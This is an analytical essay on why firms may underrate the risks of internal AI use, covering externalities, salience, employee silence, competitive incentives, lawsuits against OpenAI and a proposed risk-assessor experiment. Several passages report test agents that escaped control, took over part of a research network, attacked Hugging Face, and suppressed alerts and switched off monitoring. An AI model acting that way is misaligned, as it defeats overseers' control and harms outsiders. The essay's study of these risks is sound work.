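A firm that counts only its own losses will decline the safeguard, even though it would make everyone, taken together, £118,000 better off. Better information about the risk would not help. Even if managers thought the chance of harm was 5%, five times the true figure, the safeguard would be worth only £40,000 to the firm.

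On this explanation, neglect depends on who bears the loss, not on whether the system is internal. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt other people. Market forces add to the pressure of liability when customers are hurt, because they can go elsewhere, but provide much less discipline when other people are hurt. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in concluding that insurance can help, but this part of his argument is ordinary economics. He also lists overconfidence and availability bias among the AI industry's problems, alongside its incentives, and an organisation can easily have both biases and bad incentives.

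Michigan's fraud detector fits this explanation better than it fits misperception. False accusations brought the agency money and cost other people their savings, so the agency had little reason to look for them. The invented court cases fit the explanation badly, because the lawyers who failed to check their citations were themselves fined and publicly reprimanded, and a check would have taken minutes. The case of OpenAI's agents also fits badly. They took over part of the company's own research network before they attacked anyone else's, and even a company that cared nothing for outsiders would have wanted to prevent that.

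Some companies also have a duty to consider outsiders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it offered shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors have to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. But the duty does not specify how much weight outsiders should get, and outsiders cannot sue to enforce it under Delaware law. The firm in the example would buy the safeguard only if it valued each pound that outsiders lose at more than 26 pence of its own money.

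### When internal use is safer

The clearest advantage of internal use is probably that it involves fewer users. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would seriously misuse a model. A public service with 10 million users would have about 100 such people, whereas a firm with 500 employees would have a 0.5% chance of employing even one.

Agents weaken this advantage because one employee can start hundreds of them. Only a few of OpenAI's staff used the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but about 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the main danger is what agents do on their own, the number of agents and how long they run matter more than the number of people using them.

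Organisations can also have worse records of internal AI use than of public use, even though they own the computers. Kwon and Casper describe public access as metered and logged through fixed interfaces, while some employees can change an internal system's settings or connect it to other AI systems. The records that do exist may be unreliable. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that, according to the state attorney general, OpenAI had found internal agents able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Gioino reports that Alan Chan of GovAI called the AI tools that investigators used to review agents' records "super, super unreliable".

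Internal use is easier to reverse than some kinds of release but not others. A company can never take back a model it has published for anyone to download, but it can withdraw access that it sells through its own servers. METR treats withdrawing access as equivalent to stopping internal use, because either step ends the risks that come from people using the model. Neither step removes the risk of theft, which lasts as long as the company keeps a copy of the model. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as deleting files or adding a flaw to the next model's training data.

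The advantages of internal use are therefore real for a program that drafts answers to employees' questions about holiday pay. It acts only when someone asks, it can't change anything else, and the employee will notice a wrong answer. These advantages shrink as a system gains permissions and largely disappear for an agent that can run code, reach other systems and work overnight.

If managers were responding to real differences in safety, they would add checks whenever they gave an AI system more access. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it restricted internal work after it could not rule out critical hacking ability in a new model. The autonomy creep that the MIT researchers describe, in which organisations give agents more authority without more oversight, fits misperception better. Banks and insurers that start with back-office tasks because the results are easy to verify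 may be making a sound choice.

### Risks that companies accept for a purpose

OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately left their public safeguards off during the July tests to find out what the models could do without them. This choice doesn't show that they underestimated the risk, just as crash testing doesn't show that a car maker underestimates the danger of crashes.

Speed is another purpose. Kwon and Casper argue that companies have strong incentives to use their most capable systems internally, since automating scarce expertise, including AI research itself, gives an advantage too valuable to give up. Anthropic's share filing is the most explicit evidence that a developer can recognise the resulting danger and continue anyway. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns misaligned behaviour in internal use could undermine its research,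 including safety research, and weaken its systems or the training of future models. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company also warns its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and that AI's own contribution to research might take progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate new models.

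These warnings are strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders have thought about internal use, but much weaker evidence of how large they believe the risk is. American law requires companies to tell investors about material risks, so lawyers tend to include everything that might later prompt a lawsuit. The warnings also don't include probabilities. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays the danger down "quite a lot".

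Mowshowitz also reads it as a statement that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of its research, and that it won't slow down alone. Such a position can be rational for each company even if all of them would prefer to go slower. Suppose that better safeguards on internal agents would save a developer $20 million a year in expected losses but delay its next model by a month. The delay would cost $10 million if competitors accepted it too and $50 million if they didn't. Each developer would adopt the safeguards if the others did, but not alone. A rule requiring all of them to adopt the safeguards would change their behaviour without changing their estimates of the danger.

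A company faces a similar trade-off when it considers a release. Anthropic warns investors that delaying or withholding a model for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Internal use can reduce this harm, because the company benefits from the model while customers wait. The company therefore has a reason to be stricter about releases than about its own use, regardless of which it thinks is more dangerous.

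A company can accept a risk deliberately and still misjudge it. Its response to an accident can help show whether it did. A company that had knowingly accepted a certain chance of a break-in would learn little from one break-in, so it would have no new reason to change its rules. OpenAI changed many of its rules after July, which suggests that the danger was larger than it had expected. This evidence is imperfect, because the publicity also made another accident more damaging. Anthropic's response is harder to explain as an accepted risk. It stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began searching its old ones, so it evidently didn't consider undiscovered break-ins acceptable.

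### Public use may be the overrated side

The gap between perceived internal and public risk could also come from exaggerating the public risk. Suppose the best estimates of the chance of serious harm in a year are 3% for an internal system and 4% for a public one, but managers estimate 3% and 8%. They would think internal use is less than half as dangerous as public use, when it is three-quarters as dangerous, even though their estimate for internal use is right.

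Research on availability and on decisions from experience makes this plausible, since managers hear about other firms' chatbots mostly through the news, and a chatbot's mistakes are more newsworthy than an invoice checker's.

Public AI systems can do real harm, however. Boone reports that before California sued over internal testing, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging that it hurt children, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or others. If those allegations are even partly true, managers who worry about public chatbots may not be exaggerating much. They may also be thinking of the danger to the firm, including lawsuits and bad press, and they can be right to rate that danger high even when the danger to the public is small.

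Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether firms overrate the danger of public AI or underrate the danger of internal AI, because that requires a benchmark for both kinds of use. The existing evidence on salience mostly fits either explanation. If a firm tests its chatbot for nine hours for every hour it spends on its applicant-ranking tool, it may be testing the chatbot too much or the ranking tool too little. If the budget is fixed, the firm should move some hours to the ranking tool in either case. If the budget can change, a firm that overrates public danger could spend less, while one that underrates internal danger should spend more.

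### What staff see and what leaders hear

Organisations have no perceptions of their own. When an organisation fails to act on a danger, the people who made the decision may not have known about it, or they may have known and gone ahead anyway. In either case, other staff may have seen the danger clearly.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees about concerns they had kept from their bosses. The researchers recruited them from part-time business classes at a large urban university, and their fields included consulting, finance and advertising. According to Psych Safety, a website that summarises research on speaking up at work, 34 of the 40 (85%) could recall keeping quiet about something important because they felt they couldn't raise it, and only around half were usually at ease raising concerns. The concern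 they most often withheld was about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor.

In research on employee silence by Frances Milliken and Elizabeth Morrison of NYU Stern, interviewees said they had kept quiet about concerns at work mainly because they feared being labelled negatively or damaging relationships. The third reason was the belief that speaking up would make no difference. The sample is small, none of the interviews concerned AI, and even people who had kept quiet only once in their careers counted as silent. But an employee who doubts an internal AI tool may well have to criticise the colleague who built it or the manager who bought it, and this is the kind of concern the interviewees withheld.

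Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan later tested one possible cause of silence, feeling powerless, in a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries. NYU Stern reports that people who felt they had little power were more likely to withhold concerns. The experiment makes it more likely that powerlessness causes silence, because surveys alone could not rule out that staying silent makes people feel powerless.

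Silence may affect what employees believe. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* describes how being able to voice concerns gives people a sense of control, which they lose when they can't speak up. If feeling in control makes danger seem smaller, employees who can't speak up should see more danger in an internal system, and their leaders, who hear no complaints, should see less. The article also describes the discomfort of seeing a problem every day without being able to raise it. Some employees may relieve that discomfort by deciding the problem isn't serious, in which case they would eventually see less danger too.

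Customers are in a different position, because they have no job to lose by complaining. Suppose 1,000 customers run into a chatbot's fault and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The company is almost certain to hear. If five employees notice a fault in an internal tool and each has a 10% chance of raising it, the chance that anyone does is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Although the employees are ten times as willing to speak as the customers, their leaders will probably still hear nothing. This assumes that people decide independently. If all five employees stay quiet because the same manager dislikes bad news, the leaders are even less likely to hear anything.

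Employee silence therefore supports the salience premise for leaders but weakens any claim that a whole organisation misjudged the risk. When leaders hear a warning and carry on, incentives are the better explanation. The fears that OpenAI and Anthropic staff described to Mills could fit either case, because reporters can find out that employees are worried much more easily than they can find out what executives privately believe.

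### How lawsuits are changing the incentives

Until late 2026, the state lawsuits against OpenAI concerned its public product. The first accused the company of knowingly releasing and marketing ChatGPT while hiding its risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Some officials also wrote about the July break-in as if it involved a product release. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, although the company had used it only in its own tests.

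California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its internal practices. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that puts growth before safety. He also makes the externality argument, writing that people who rely on computers should not have to "bear the cost" of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

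No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

Bonta writes that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. This wording allows for both incentives and misperception, because staff may have seen the danger and accepted it, or may not have been paying attention. The company may also have known that its models were dangerous without knowing that the test environment was flawed. OpenAI's internal documents from before July could settle some of these questions if they come out in the lawsuit.

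Xinhua reports that OpenAI told Bonta's investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. This fits the salience premise for the public, but not for OpenAI's own investigators, who must have known about all of them.

The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, a legal claim about interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the return of money it obtained improperly, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum, but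 the orders and the loss of profits would probably still affect the company's incentives more.

Four days earlier, several non-profit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders to show that they know the danger, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Such statements make general ignorance an unlikely explanation, but they concern AI as a whole. Someone who expects a serious risk of disaster within decades can still be far too confident about the safety of a particular internal test.

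Liability can correct the firm's calculation in the earlier example. If the firm had to pay for all £21 million of harm, the safeguard would be worth £168,000 to it, and it would spend the £50,000. But victims have to discover who harmed them. If they trace only a quarter of their harm to the firm, its expected bill for an accident is £6 million, the safeguard is worth £48,000, and the firm still won't buy it. Liability is therefore weakest for the internal errors that outsiders are least likely to notice. Anthropic searched its old records, but another company might decide not to if every incident it found could add to a penalty.

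A firm also can't pay more than it has. If the one in the example would go bankrupt after losing £5 million, the safeguard is worth at most £40,000 to its owners, however large the court's award. Insurance could help if insurers inspected a company's safeguards and charged more for weak ones. Trout thinks this could work for rare catastrophes at AI developers, but only if governments require carefully designed cover. Anthropic warns in its filing that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites cyber insurance as a discouraging precedent. That market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would let insurers make clients reduce risk as well as price it.

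### An experiment to separate the explanations

A useful experiment would ask professional risk assessors to rate the same AI system, changing only who uses it. For example, half the assessors would read that a company's own finance staff use an agent that checks and pays invoices, and half that customers use it through an accounting service. The number of users, the agent's permissions and the people an error would hurt must be the same in both versions. Otherwise the assessors could reasonably conclude that one system is safer.

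The researchers would also vary the degree of control. Half of each group would read that an employee can stop any payment, and the other half that payments go through automatically. Both versions would report three harmful errors in 1,000 carefully checked payments, counted after any corrections by staff. An assessor who still thinks the first system is safer is responding to the feeling of control, because the figure already includes the benefit of real control. A longer list of failures is a good reason to expect more failures, so every version would mention the same three errors, but only half would describe one of them vividly.

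Each assessor would estimate how many harmful errors will occur in the next 10,000 payments (the best estimate is 30) and then decide how much to spend on a safeguard. Asking both questions would separate belief from willingness to act. For the spending question, the researchers could also vary who would pay for the errors and whether the safeguard would delay an important project.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
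|---|---|
| Estimates well below 30 for the internal version only | Misperception of internal use |
| Estimates well above 30 for the public version only | Public use is overrated |
| Estimates near 30 for both, but less spending when outsiders bear the loss | The harm falls on others |
| Estimates near 30 for both, but less spending when the safeguard causes delay | The risk serves a purpose |
| The label makes no difference to estimates or spending | Real differences in safety, which the experiment removed, may explain the gap elsewhere |

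A study with about 350 assessors would have an 80% chance of detecting the label's effect if it shifted estimates by 0.3 of a standard deviation, which is fairly small. The same assessors could be used for the comparisons of control and of incident records, because each reads one version of every detail. Testing whether the label matters more when staff have less control would take several times as many assessors.

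The experiment shares a weakness with the hazard surveys, because both make people think about a system they might otherwise have ignored. A second stage could address this by giving each assessor files on ten systems but only enough time to examine three. The researchers would swap the internal and external labels between assessors and record which files they opened. If assessors rate internal systems as accurately as public ones when asked, but seldom choose to open the files on internal systems, then a firm would gain more from scheduling regular reviews of its internal AI than from teaching its managers about risk.
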